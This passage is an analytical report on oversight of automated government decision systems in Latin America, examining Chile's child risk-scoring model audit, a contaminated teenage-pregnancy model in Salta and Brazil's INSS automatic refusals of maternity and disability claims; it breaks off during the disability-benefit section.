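# Oversight failures in automated government decision systems: evidence from Latin America and lessons for deploying AI agents

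## How Latin American governments automate decisions, and what is meant to check them

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, or produces a score or match that an official then acts on. Governments across Latin America use such systems to grant or refuse pensions, rank households for social benefits, assign children to schools and look for wanted people in crowds. When the software makes a mistake, someone can lose an income or the police can stop the wrong person. Oversight means the checks that let people inside or outside the agency using a system notice, stop and correct its errors.

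The deployer is the public body that uses a system and answers for its decisions. The term distinguishes it from the software's developer, which is often a private firm or another agency. In *Artificial Intelligence in the State*, a study of ten government projects for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, García (2024) explains that under the American Convention on Human Rights, the state remains responsible when a company develops the tool, and that this responsibility extends to the purchase contract and the licence.

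### Three kinds of system

People tend to call all of these systems "AI", which hides differences that matter to anyone trying to check them. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. It separates systems only where a technical difference changes what people can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. Three broader groups are enough to follow the checks described here: systems that decide by fixed rules, statistical models that score or match, and AI agents that take actions.

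In a fixed-rule system, people write the conditions and software applies them. Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) decides a growing share of pension and benefit claims this way. Its software relies partly on answers that claimants give when they file, and it can refuse a claim without an official examining it (an automatic refusal). Automatic analysis covered 2.2 million INSS claims in 2023, up 70% from the year before, according to a federal audit reported by the news site Anota Manaus.

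An expert can at least read rules like these, but may not foresee what they will do. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed what a human mind can follow, and that even one clear rule can discriminate when applied to real data. Their example is a rule that denies a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. It may exclude women on maternity leave, even though it doesn't mention women.

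Developers build a statistical model by feeding past records to a program that finds patterns in them, rather than by writing the rule themselves. The model then turns a new person's data into a number or a match. According to the OECD's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, from the pandemic years, Colombia used such a model in Sisbén, its system for classifying people for social programmes. The model used gradient boosting (a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to grade a person's "prosperity" from 0 to 100 from survey answers about income and living conditions. Public bodies then used the score to decide who could receive a benefit.

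Facial recognition systems belong in the same group, though they produce a match instead of a score. The City of Buenos Aires's Fugitive Facial Recognition System (SRFP, from its Spanish initials) compared faces with a list of fugitives, and the law limited it to that list.

How well outsiders can understand a model depends partly on which technique the deployer chooses. Colombia's Constitutional Court receives more than 2,000 petitions a day to protect fundamental rights. A person needs about 36 minutes to read and summarise each one, so a day's petitions take about 1,200 hours to read. The court therefore adopted software to sort them. Civil society groups objected that the first version, from early 2019, was opaque. By mid-2020 the court had replaced its neural networks with topic modelling, a simpler technique that the OECD describes as fully explainable and traceable.

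An AI agent uses a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, to pursue a goal over many steps by operating other software. If an agency gave an agent a pension file with a gap in the contributions, it might query the employer's records, write to the claimant for a payslip, read the scan that comes back, amend the file and order the payment, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Uruguay's digital government agency piloted a much simpler assistant in 2018 that could recover a user's password. The failures that auditors and courts have documented in the region come from rules and models rather than agents.

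Examiners need different evidence for each of the three groups. To check a rule, an examiner has to read it and run it against real cases. A model's errors show up only when the examiner compares its scores or matches with the facts for a great many people, so a single case reveals very little. For an agent, the examiner also needs a log of what it did and in what order, because it may take different steps on two similar files.

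### The chain of checks

*Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* (Martorell and Porrúa, 2026), a technical note for the Inter-American Development Bank, lists decisions that a government's AI committee should expect to face. These include whether a pilot should go into production, whether the data are good enough, whether an outside supplier offers acceptable guarantees of audit and control, when human supervision is compulsory, and when the agency should suspend a system that behaves unexpectedly. The agency makes these decisions internally. Affected people, bodies with legal powers and outside auditors supply the rest of the chain of oversight, which has seven links. The rule that causes problems for women on maternity leave is a convenient example for showing how the chain works.

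As a first check, the agency tests the system before use on past cases whose correct answers it knows. This should catch errors that are visible in advance, such as a jump in refusals among women of childbearing age. For a statistical model, testers also have to check whether the recorded event it predicts is a fair substitute for what the agency cares about, and whether the model performs as well on people whose records were not used to build it.

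Systems change after launch. Approval of rule changes requires someone with authority over the policy, not just the programmer, to accept the risk of each new rule before it takes effect. This should catch changes whose consequences nobody has weighed. A routine update could easily add the maternity rule to software that passed all its tests two years earlier.

In human review, an official examines a single output before or after it takes effect. The review should catch cases that do not fit the software's rules, for example when the official sees a birth certificate in the file that the software missed. To do this, the official needs time to open the file and the power to override the software. Where refusal is automatic, officials review a case only if someone asks them to.

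The next check is notice and appeal, because the claimant is usually the person to ask about the facts of her case. Contestation lets an affected person learn of a decision, get reasons for it, correct the data and have the decision reversed. It should catch errors that only she can see. For example, she knows she was on leave, and the agency may not. All four parts have to work. If the agency tells her only that she failed to meet the requirements, she can't tell what to correct. Contestation also can't catch a case where a risk model wrongly passes over a child in danger, because no one gets a letter and so no one appeals.

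The agency should monitor its decisions for patterns that staff can't see in a single case. Staff track refusal rates, complaints and reversals over time and across groups, and investigate changes such as a rise in refusals of women in the month after a system update.

Oversight bodies set up by law, such as a data protection authority or a legislative commission, should catch uses that exceed legal limits and be able to demand answers from an agency reluctant to examine its own system. Their powers vary widely by country. García reports that Brazil has had a general data protection law in force since 2020, with an authority to enforce it, and that Chile's Congress approved a new law and a new agency in August 2024. Paraguay had no general data protection law when García wrote later that year.

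The last check is the independent audit, a structured examination of a particular system with documented findings. It is meant to catch what insiders missed or had reasons not to report. An audit is second-party if the deployer or a funder commissions it and third-party if outsiders do it on their own initiative. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) don't count journalism, advocacy, policy mapping or national "readiness" rankings as audits, because these can be useful without anyone examining a system. By that definition, they find fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia. They write for the Eticas Foundation, whose sister company sells audits, so they have an interest in reporting a shortage, but they name the cases they count, and anyone can add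 ones they missed.

The checks on automated decisions depend on one another. If an agency monitors its system by counting successful appeals, undelivered refusal letters will make the system look sound, because people who don't know they were refused are unlikely to appeal. An auditor can reconstruct a decision three years later only if someone kept the version of the rule that produced it.

These checks also cost money. Martorell and Porrúa concede that verifying non-discrimination or explainability takes specialists whom governments often lack and can slow the first deployments, but they argue that it pays for itself in the medium term through fewer legal and operational problems. They also warn that demanding full compliance with every principle at once could block useful systems, especially in weaker administrations. That concern is fair for generative models, which are hard for anyone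 to explain, but much weaker for a fixed rule, which an agency can test on last year's claims before it refuses anybody.

### How many systems there are

Nobody has a complete list of the algorithms that Latin American governments use. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Latin American Welfare States* (Smart, 2024) analysed 234 public algorithms in the region. Galdon Clavell and Magaard still used that figure in 2026 and added that there is little or no public information on whether these systems are in use, which institution owns them or how well they perform.

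Later counts are larger. *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, recorded 772 AI systems in 25 countries and territories, including 259 in Colombia, 122 in Brazil and 109 in Mexico. By the project's first anniversary, around March 2026, the team had documented more than 1,000 in 27 countries. Part of the rise must come from researchers looking harder, so it is not a growth rate. Colombia's high count may also partly reflect the fact that the researchers are based there.

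The newer work fills one of the gaps. Gutiérrez and colleagues classed 730 of their 772 systems as active, pilots included, and sorted those by type of public body. It is less clear whether the systems work. The team keeps a separate register of 400 automated decision systems in Colombia, and found public information on results for just 23% of them, on the amount invested for 28%, and on the source of the money for 13%. Of the register's entries, 37% are robotic process automation, which is software that repeats set clerical steps. A count of "AI" leaves such software out, even though a system of fixed rules can refuse thousands of people.

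For *TIC Governo 2025* (2026), Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre on the information society, surveyed public bodies by telephone between July 2025 and April 2026. It got answers from 576 federal and state bodies, a response rate of 74%. According to the results table, *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais, por uso de tecnologias de inteligência artificial*, 59% of federal and state bodies had used AI in the previous twelve months. The share was 70% among federal bodies and 58% among state bodies. By branch, it was 94% in the judiciary and 55% in the executive, which pays benefits and runs the police. Among municipal governments, 27% had used AI.

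These figures are the shares of organisations that use any AI for any purpose. A court that uses AI to transcribe its hearings counts the same as an agency that uses it to score applicants, and an agency that refuses claims automatically using rule-based software may have reported using no AI. The most common purpose was improving internal operations, reported by 44% of all federal and state bodies. About a quarter used AI to oversee public spending, for example in audits and fraud detection. The survey shows that AI is now common in Brazilian government, but it doesn't measure how many decisions about people depend on AI.

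For *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), Chile's transparency council, the Consejo para la Transparencia, asked 18 institutions for information about systems that affect access to subsidies, benefits and services. Ten replied that they had automated or semi-automated systems, in areas that included the state pension, medical leave, school admission and the assignment of polling places, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). Five institutions did not provide everything the council requested. Six of the ten had no section about the systems on their websites, though the council recommends one. The council also checked ten other bodies that did have such a section, and seven of them had used it to declare that they had no such tools.

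### Why Brazil and Buenos Aires dominate the record

Three Brazilian audit bodies have reported on automatic decisions at INSS. The institute's own audit office is not independent in the sense above. The federal comptroller, CGU, belongs to the executive branch and examined, among other things, how new rules for refusing claims came into force. The federal court of accounts, TCU, is the government's external auditor. Most countries in the region have no comparable reports. The SRFP is well documented because two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged it in court. The court ordered technical examinations, and the system was ruled unconstitutional in 2022.

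Elsewhere, researchers have had to work with what agencies chose to give them. García reports that public information was mostly incomplete and fragmentary, that agencies answered formal requests late or only in part, and that officials were reluctant to take part in the research. Many projects had also ended before anyone could study them, because the money ran out after the pilot or a new administration had other priorities.

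The number of known failures in a country is a poor guide to how well its systems work. Chile scores 70.6 and Brazil 67.4 on the regional AI index that Martorell and Porrúa reproduce, but the index rates things like infrastructure, data, talent and governance, and does not count wrong decisions. The Chilean council's work concerns what agencies disclose. Brazil's errors are on record because its auditors pulled files and checked them. A country with no such reports may have fewer errors, more errors or the same ones.

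## Testing before use: risk scores for children and for teenage pregnancy

Developers normally test a statistical model on records they held back while building it. A Chilean model that scores children for risk did well on such a test in 2019. Auditors then found that it predicted something other than what officials said, and that it missed about a quarter of the cases it was built to find.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise Eticas's 2019–2020 audit but cannot name the country because of a confidentiality agreement. They place the model in the Southern Cone and report that it covers 3.9 million children and uses 280 variables. Valderrama's *The Child Alert System* (2021) links the audit to Chile. Officials at the Ministry of Social Development and Family said in an interview for that study that Eticas had been hired to audit Chile's Child Alert System, and the developers' report, which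 Valderrama obtained under Chile's transparency law, gives the same two figures. The audit itself is unpublished, so its findings are public only through the auditors' summary, and readers can compare only some of the numbers with the developers' report.

The ministry awarded the contract in October 2018 to the only bidder, a partnership between Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology. Their model gives each child a score based on administrative records, such as school results, household income, crime near the home and the family's past dealings with the child protection agency. Each month the system produces a ranked list for local children's offices and suggests an alert for any child in the top 5% of scores. Staff then offer the family voluntary help. The offices began as a pilot in twelve municipalities. The developers finished their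 report at the end of June 2019, about three months after the ministry signed the agreement for the first office.

### A target chosen because it was predictable

The ministry wanted to find children whose rights were at risk of violation. No government register records that directly, so the developers needed a proxy target, a recorded event that a model learns to predict in place of the harm. They considered contact with SENAME, then Chile's child protection agency, in the two years after 30 June 2016. They tried five versions, ranging from entry into any SENAME programme to separation from the family. The models predicted separation best, and according to the auditors the developers chose it for that reason.

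Many children suffer serious harm but never enter a separation programme. The agency may have no room, a judge may decide against it, or nobody may report the case. If two children suffer the same neglect but only one lives in a town with a free place in a residential home, only that child becomes a true case in the data. The model then treats a difference in available beds as a difference in danger. Such a model ranks children by how closely they resemble the agency's past cases, so a child from a group that the agency has always overlooked will tend to get a low score.

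In the developers' report, the definition of separation that performed best also included adolescents in juvenile detention, so a teenager locked up for an offence and a baby removed from a violent home counted as the same outcome. The auditors describe the chosen target more narrowly, as entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. The ministry would not tell Valderrama which definition it had put into use.

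The developers defended contact with SENAME as the closest observable thing to a rights violation in the records. They had considered deaths related to abuse, but these were rare and harder to predict, and they thought it would be strange to tell families about a score trained on children's deaths. These points are reasonable, and any other target would also have been a proxy. But they don't justify choosing among the five by predictability, because how well a model predicts an event doesn't show how well that event tracks the harm. The auditors recommended that the ministry tell every user what the model actually predicts.

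The developers also checked the scores against deaths from all causes, which they had not trained the model to predict. With one model for all ages, the top 5% of scores contained 69% to 78% of the children who were later separated and 5% to 25% of those who died, depending on age group. A random 5% of children would include about 5% of deaths, so the model did no better than chance for four- and five-year-olds, the group with the lowest figure (assuming the developers took the top 5% within each age group). This comparison is rough, since many children die of illnesses unrelated to neglect, but it suggests that a model can be good at predicting separation and poor at predicting other things that a child protection office would want to prevent.

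### What an AUC of 0.94 leaves out

The headline result was an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.94. The ROC curve plots the share of true cases that a model flags against the share of other people it flags by mistake, at every possible alert threshold. The area under it is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later separated than to a randomly chosen child who was not. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

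An AUC of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that 94% of the model's predictions are right. Separation happened to about 3 children in every 1,000, so a model that never flagged anyone would be right 99.7% of the time without finding any of those children. A children's office also never has to make the comparison that AUC measures, between one child who will be separated and one who won't. It gets a list of children who score above a threshold, and needs to know who is on the list and who is missing from it.

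The detection rate, the share of true cases that the system flags, was 73% at the threshold that triggered alerts, so the model scored roughly one in four separated children as not at risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that a caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" might give less attention to a child it did not flag.

The remaining question depends on precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Valderrama notes that the developers' report gives no rate of false positives, but the audit's figures are enough for an estimate. The table applies them to all 3.9 million children as an illustration and does not count real alerts.

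| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top 5%) | 8,500 | 186,500 | 195,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,200 | 3,701,800 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

At a rate of 3 per 1,000, there are 11,700 true cases. The model catches 73% of them, about 8,500, and misses the other 3,200. It flags 195,000 children in total, so its precision is about 4.4%, meaning roughly one flagged child in 23 is a true case.

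The auditors are not quite right to attribute the high AUC partly to the rarity of separation. If a third of all children were separated, but the scores of separated and other children were distributed as they are now, the AUC would be the same and precision would be far higher. The AUC is misleading here because it ignores how rare separation is, which is the main reason so many flagged children are not true cases.

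The auditors recommended that the ministry make the detection rate the main figure it gives caseworkers. This would be an improvement, but the detection rate alone can also mislead, because an agency can raise it to 100% by flagging every child in the country. Caseworkers need the precision too, so that they know how often a flagged family is not a true case.

The model could still help an office with few case managers and no better way to choose whom to visit, because children in the flagged group are nearly fifteen times as likely to be separated as children in general. The offices also worked on a much smaller scale than the table, serving 3,354 children in August 2020, and precision is probably higher at the very top of the list than across the whole 5%. Some of the 186,500 "false" cases must also be children who badly need help but were never taken from their homes, though we can't tell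 how many because the test counted only separation.

### Children missing from the test

A test result applies only to people like those in the test. The Chilean developers left 16- and 17-year-olds out of training and testing because they needed to follow each child for two years and SENAME dealt only with people under 18. They still recommended using the model on that group, because the ministry had to reach all children and they thought it reasonable to assume that the risk factors were similar to those at 14 and 15. The auditors found that every month the system was scoring these adolescents and another excluded group, children with no information about their parents on file.

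The developers' assumption about older adolescents may be true, but they could have checked it. Everyone who was 16 at the cut-off date stayed under 18 for at least another year, so a one-year follow-up would have shown whether the model ranked them as well as it ranked younger children.

The test also included children whom the offices were not meant to serve. According to Valderrama, the system marks a child as "does not apply" if the records show the child is already in SENAME's network or before the courts. Yet 75 of the model's 280 variables came from SENAME's records on children and their families. Without these variables, the detection rate fell from 69% to 40% for children aged three and under, and from 78% to 63% for those aged 14 and 15.

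The reported detection rate is therefore probably too high for the children the offices are there to help. Children already known to the agency are likely the easiest to predict, and they count towards the 73% even though the office will not take them from the list. The size of the error is uncertain, because some SENAME variables describe parents and siblings and would still be useful for a child with no record. The developers could have settled this by removing the children who "do not apply" and recalculating the rate.

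Gaps in the records caused further problems. About 80% of the children were missing from the risk records of Chile Crece Contigo, the early childhood programme, and about two-thirds had no neighbourhood crime data. The developers replaced every missing value with a zero and added markers for children who did not appear in a given source. So a zero for a mother's drug use could mean that a health worker had asked and found none, or that nobody had asked.

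Some recorded problems were also too rare for the model to estimate their effect reliably. Only 0.3% of children had a mother with recorded substance abuse, and almost none had a mother with a recorded mental disability, yet both variables carried large weights. The auditors advised removing them from the model and handling such cases with explicit rules that officials could read and question.

### Disparities that remained after removing indigenous status

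The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. The auditors still found that it predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for others (1.0 against 0.78 on their measure of disparity). This can happen because other variables contain much of the same information. For example, if indigenous families are more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods, a model that uses the neighbourhood will partly reproduce the difference. Leaving the variable out also made the disparity harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

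CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, quotes a response to concerns about race in such systems, which says that in Chile "we frankly don't see similar concerns about race." The researcher Paz Peña called this dismissal "difficult to understand", given the evidence of racism and racialised poverty in the country. The audit's figures support Peña at least in that leaving indigenous status out of the model did not remove the concern about race.

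The model also predicted high risk for Chilean citizens at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think migrant children were probably underrepresented in the data, because many lack a national identification number, so the low rate may mean that the model misses them. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Children were twice as likely to get one if there was information about their mother on file, and less likely if there was information about their father. The model had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Valderrama attributes this to the data sources, because programmes like Chile Crece Contigo collect far more about mothers.

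If courts do separate indigenous children more often, a model that predicts separation accurately will give them higher scores, so a disparity in predictions does not prove error. Finding out whether the model is worse for one group requires comparing detection and false alarms across groups, as the auditors recommended the ministry do. Better statistics would not settle whether the agency's past decisions were right. If it was too quick to remove indigenous children, an accurate model of its decisions will repeat the mistake.

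Poverty raises the same problem. When the government announced the system, Eticas warned publicly that it would work as a poverty detector. Eticas later audited the system and found that predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. The developers' own report describes the same pattern, so the evidence does not come only from a firm that had predicted it. Poorer families use more public services and leave more records, so the model detected separations better among poor children than among rich ones. The developers could not measure this gap properly because they knew the household's socioeconomic classification for fewer than a third of the children.

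The developers argued that this bias mattered less here than it would in a tool for deciding parole, because a high score led only to an offer of voluntary help. They also tested the model without the SENAME variables, found that the results were worse for most age groups, and kept the variables. They advised training staff to remember that the model was less sensitive for better-off families. Valderrama replies that even voluntary help can do harm. A family that asked for nothing may find the visit invasive or stigmatizing, and the visit may start conflicts at home that nobody records. More alerts in poor neighbourhoods also lead to more visits there, which can produce more alerts.

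An unwanted visit is a much smaller harm than a longer prison term. But the argument that the help is voluntary applies only to children who are flagged, not to a child in a wealthy home whom the model misses.

### What became of the Chilean model

The developers' replies all come from their 2019 report, which predates the audit. CSDA, the Auckland research centre that led the work, describes it as a feasibility study on its project page, *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*. That is partly fair, since the ministry decided to put a model into operation and was responsible for testing whatever it used. The developers had recommended an ethics review, quality checks on the tool and an evaluation of its effects. But they had also recommended scoring 16- and 17-year-olds without a test, so the untested assumption did not begin with the ministry.

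The predictive tool had identified 57% of the children receiving help from the pilot offices in November 2020. Alerts from Chile Crece Contigo accounted for 32% and local professionals for 11%. Ministry officials said in interviews for Valderrama's study that improving the model was not a priority, partly for budget reasons. It isn't known whether the ministry adopted any of the auditors' recommendations.

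The children's offices have since become permanent. A law now requires them to use a "targeting instrument" to detect risks to children, and a 2022 decree regulates the instrument. The Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's resolution *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información de Protección* (2026) lists it as one of five parts of the national child protection information system and allows offices to process a child's data with it before the child enters their care. The resolution doesn't specify whether the instrument is the model that Eticas audited. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume that the audited system is still running.

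The resolution does provide for periodic evaluations or audits, or access to usage logs, to check how people use personal data and whether the data are secure. An auditor could complete such a check without calculating a detection rate. The government's figures on the offices have a similar gap. Dipres, Chile's budget office, cites 2021 monitoring in which 75% of the children the offices served reduced their risk, but that figure leaves out any child the targeting missed.

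### Contaminated data in Salta

Before building its own system, the Chilean team reviewed several foreign ones, including a tool for predicting teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta. Valderrama says Microsoft developed the tool for the provincial Ministry of Early Childhood. The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires later audited the tool from outside by reconstructing its published methodology. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, citing Pedace and others (2022), report that the laboratory found contamination in the training data and bias in the database.

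Contamination means that information from the test records has got into the records used to build the model. The model can then score well by matching test records to ones it was built on. Results from the Chilean project show how large the effect can be. One version of its random forest, a technique that combines the votes of many decision trees, had a perfect AUC of 1.000 on the records used to build it and 0.834 on records the developers had held back. Testing it only on the original records would have made the model look flawless. If some of the test records are copies of training records, the result will usually fall between the scores for the original and held-back records.

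Copies of training records can easily end up in the test data by mistake. When an event is rare, developers often duplicate the true cases to give the model more examples to learn from. In a hypothetical database with 100 girls who became pregnant, suppose the developers make ten copies of each of these girls' records before setting aside a random third of the data for testing. For any copy in the test data, the chance that the other nine are also there is about one in 20,000, so almost every pregnant girl in the test data is also in the training data. A model that had only memorised the records would detect nearly all of them, and the test would not show the developers how it performs on girls who are not in the training data. Developers can avoid this problem in any real system by dividing the records first and copying only those used for training.

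Duplicating true cases in the test creates a second problem, because it makes a rare event look common. The Chilean model detects 73% of separated children and raises a false alarm for about 4.8% of other children. Its precision is about 4.4% in the real population, but would be 94% in a test with equal numbers of separated and other children.

Records changed after the fact can also contaminate a test. The Chilean developers used records gathered in 2018 to reconstruct what officials had known in 2016, and they warned that someone might have changed the records in between. If a social worker updated a family's file after a child's removal, the model could be "predicting" the removal partly from its consequences. Siblings could also contaminate the test, because the developers divided the children at random. Unless they kept families together, one child could be in the training data while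 a brother or sister with the same parents, home and neighbourhood was in the test data.

Separating the training data from the test data would not remove bias in the database. Officials don't hear about every teenage pregnancy, and a family with money and a private doctor can keep one out of public records more easily than a family that depends on public services. A model trained on these records would learn to predict which pregnancies are recorded, and testing it against the same records would not reveal the error. Detecting it would require information from outside the database, such as a survey that also reached girls who don't use public services.

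The Buenos Aires researchers could find the contamination as outsiders because Salta's method was public. In Chile, the developers did not publish their code, and the ministry refused to release figures on how the tool was performing in use.

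## Approving rule changes: how Brazil's social security institute came to refuse claims automatically

Testing a system before launch can't cover rules that an agency adds later. INSS, Brazil's social security institute, began deciding claims automatically in September 2017, starting with old-age pensions for urban workers. It has since added hundreds of rules. After one change in August 2022, its software was refusing more than 10,000 maternity-pay claims a month on a ground that officials had seldom used. Nobody above the technical staff had to approve the change.

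INSS automated because it could not keep up with its work. When it brought automation into its app in 2018, it had about two million requests waiting, ranging from medical appointments to pensions, according to Rest of World's *Brazil's AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025). *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) describes a series of practical steps rather than a plan. INSS first accepted database records in place of paper proof, then took applications online, and after that software could process a claim from filing to decision. The federal comptroller (CGU) found in 2020 that INSS had not identified the risks before or during this change. CGU's follow-up audit, *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), covers the period in which automatic refusals rose sharply.

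### From the online form to the decision

A claimant files through the Meu INSS website or app, or by phone with an operator who follows a script. The form asks questions, many of them yes-or-no, and has labelled fields for documents. The automation checks whether a labelled field contains a file, but does not read the file. It ignores anything the claimant uploads under "other documents" or adds after filing.

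The software then looks the claimant up in government databases. The main one is the CNIS, a national register of jobs, pay and contributions. People who claim social assistance must also appear in the Cadastro Único, the register for social programmes. Nicolás and Sampaio cite a 2021 audit by the federal court of accounts, which found incomplete, invalid or inconsistent information in 24.3 million CNIS entries for individuals.

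The software uses the answers and the records to assign the claim a set of codes that INSS calls "divergences". Each code marks a feature of the claim, such as "the claimant is not in the Cadastro Único" or "the simulator finds no right to a pension", and does not necessarily indicate a discrepancy. INSS had 110 of these codes in August 2022. Some allow an automatic grant, and others allow only an automatic refusal.

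A scenario is a stored combination of divergences, answers and labelled attachments that triggers a set action. A tool named Workflow compares each new claim with the stored scenarios. When one matches, Workflow forwards the claim to the benefit systems, which can grant it, asks the claimant for documents, or refuses the claim immediately. Claims that the software can't settle go to an official. INSS also writes the letters in advance, as fragments of text that the software combines to suit the scenario. In April 2023 the system held 715 scenarios, 455 of which had matched at least one claim.

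In the most common scenarios, the system requests documents and an official is then supposed to take over. But a separate deadline tool can end the claim before that happens. It refuses a social assistance claim if, 35 days after the request, the person has neither sent the documents nor booked an appointment to deliver them. It also cancels any medical examination or social assessment the person was waiting for.

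INSS also uses Workflow for requests from people who already receive a benefit, such as requests to change where INSS pays it. An internal audit of these requests, *Gestão da fila de requerimentos de manutenção de benefícios*, found that Workflow asked for unnecessary documents in some cases and too few in others. The automation also refused some requests with no guarantee that anyone had analysed them.

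### Which parts use machine learning

Journalists and researchers often describe all of this as AI. Rest of World reports that the app uses computer vision and language processing to scan uploaded documents. In 2019 Dataprev, the state-owned company that builds INSS's systems, presented a machine-learning system named Isaac, which it said could read documents and check several databases at once. Nicolás and Sampaio found that INSS and Dataprev later dropped the name, but they could not find out why and kept "Isaac" as their own name for the whole system. When they asked for details of the AI under Brazil's access to information law, INSS refused, citing system security.

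INSS's *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), an internal audit by auditors with access to the system, describes a narrower role for machine learning. According to the audit, Workflow applies preset rules, while a second tool, Decision Support (STD, from its Portuguese initials), uses machine learning to search the backlog, group similar claims and identify which groups are suitable for automatic action. STD can also create scenarios for those groups. Machine learning can therefore influence which rules exist, but a fixed rule still decides the claim.

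CGU did not audit STD because INSS had only just started to use it. CGU traced the refusals described below to fixed rules. Neither audit found that the automation read claimants' documents. The document-reading software in the press reports may be used for other benefits, such as sick pay, which neither audit covered.

These refusals came from fixed rules, so a manager asked to approve a rule such as "refuse if the answer is no" could have asked how claimants would understand the question.

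### Faster decisions, mostly refusals

INSS's backlog of initial claims fell from 1.6 million in December 2021 to about 887,000 a year later, according to its *Relatório de Gestão* for 2022. Nicolás and Sampaio report that the share of claims decided by software rose from 2% in January 2021 to 45% in December 2022. They also cite INSS's statement that people with up-to-date records could get a survivor's pension within 12 hours.

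The table shows CGU's figures for the decisions on five benefits: two kinds of retirement pension, urban maternity pay, and the assistance benefits for disabled and for elderly people.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grants | 285,989 | 455,829 |
| Automatic refusals | 204,275 | 869,558 |
| Refusals as a share of automatic decisions | 41.7% | 65.6% |
| Refusals as a share of officials' decisions | 53.0% | 50.9% |
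| Refusals as a share of all decisions | 51.6% | 54.5% |

(CGU truncates the automatic shares to 41% and 65%.) INSS made about 1.27 million more decisions on these benefits in 2022 than in 2021, and software accounted for two-thirds of the increase. But four-fifths of the additional automatic decisions were refusals. Automation helped clear the queue mainly through refusals, and some of the people refused will have rejoined it with a new claim.

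A rising share of refusals doesn't prove that the software was wrong, because officials might have refused some of these claims anyway, as CGU points out. But if software had only taken over refusals from officials, the overall refusal rate would have stayed about the same, and it rose by almost three percentage points. At the 2021 rate, INSS would have refused about 156,000 fewer claims in 2022. Those extra refusals were not necessarily errors, since the mix of claims may also have changed. Online filing removed the staff who used to screen claims at the counter, so more hopeless claims probably reach the system.

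INSS's rule for refusing retirement pensions is much safer than some of its others because it treats every period of work as valid. When someone applies, a simulator adds up all the periods in the CNIS and any that the claimant has entered, ignoring warnings on the record. The software refuses the claim only if the total still falls short under every pension rule. It refused 241,586 claims this way in 2022, more than under the maternity and disability rules described below combined.

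CGU considered the reasoning sound but objected that INSS must also examine any correction to the CNIS that a claimant requests, which an immediate refusal skips. The auditors suggested that the software create a task for an official to check the correction afterwards. Claimants can also lose out if they don't mention work in hazardous conditions, which the simulator can't calculate properly. Still, unlike the maternity rule, this rule gives the claimant the benefit of every doubt that the software can recognise.

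### One question about leaving work

Under Brazilian law, a parent must stop working while she receives maternity pay. In August 2022 INSS introduced a scenario that relied on a single question in the form, which asked whether there had been an *afastamento* (absence) from paid activity since the start of the leave. The software refused everyone who answered "no".

*Afastamento* can mean a temporary absence or a permanent departure. The form did not explain that a temporary absence was enough, and CGU thought a claimant could easily take the word to mean a permanent departure. A mother at home with her baby who planned to return to her job in a few months might then honestly answer "no" and lose the benefit.

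Between January and July 2022, not leaving work was the ground for 1% to 2% of each month's refusals of urban maternity pay. Soon after the new scenario came in, it accounted for 21.7% and was the most common ground. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and 51,883 of the 2022 refusals were automatic. Officials made the other 8,496, not much more than the 2021 total, so almost all of the increase came from the software.

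INSS told Rest of World that automation mirrors the standards of conventional analysis, but it clearly didn't when claims were refused because a woman had kept working. CGU suggests that officials rarely refused claims for this reason because it is hard to prove. The scenario did not require that proof and relied on one answer to an unclear question.

Officials may have been too lenient, and the software may have caught women who really were at work. CGU did not reopen the files, so nobody knows how many of the 51,883 refusals were wrong. But a woman who had kept working and wanted the money anyway would have had every reason to answer "yes", so the question was a poor way to catch dishonest claimants and mostly caught honest or confused ones. INSS could have phoned a few dozen of the women who answered "no" to find out whether they were still working or had misunderstood the question.

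INSS later reworded the question, which now asks whether the person "went without working" from the birth, adoption, medical certificate or non-criminal abortion. The new wording is clearer, but answering "no" still leads straight to a refusal, and the software still does not compare the answer with the CNIS. INSS's internal auditors found two such refusals in a sample from the first half of 2025. In both cases the CNIS showed that the woman had been off work. One woman applied again and got the benefit after an official looked at her claim. The other was not insured at the time of the birth, so INSS was right to refuse her but gave the wrong reason.

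In 26 of the sampled maternity claims, the woman seemed confused by another question on the same form, about which category of insured worker she belonged to. This did no harm, because the software checks that answer against the CNIS and uses the CNIS version. INSS could have handled the question about work similarly, or sent every "no" to an official.

### Declared work and the disability benefit

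The assistance benefit for disabled people goes to those on low incomes, and by law INSS suspends it when a recipient takes up paid work. Applicants must first enter or update their details in the Cadastro Único, which asks whether they do any paid work, including informal work. INSS treated a "yes" as a reason to refuse the benefit.

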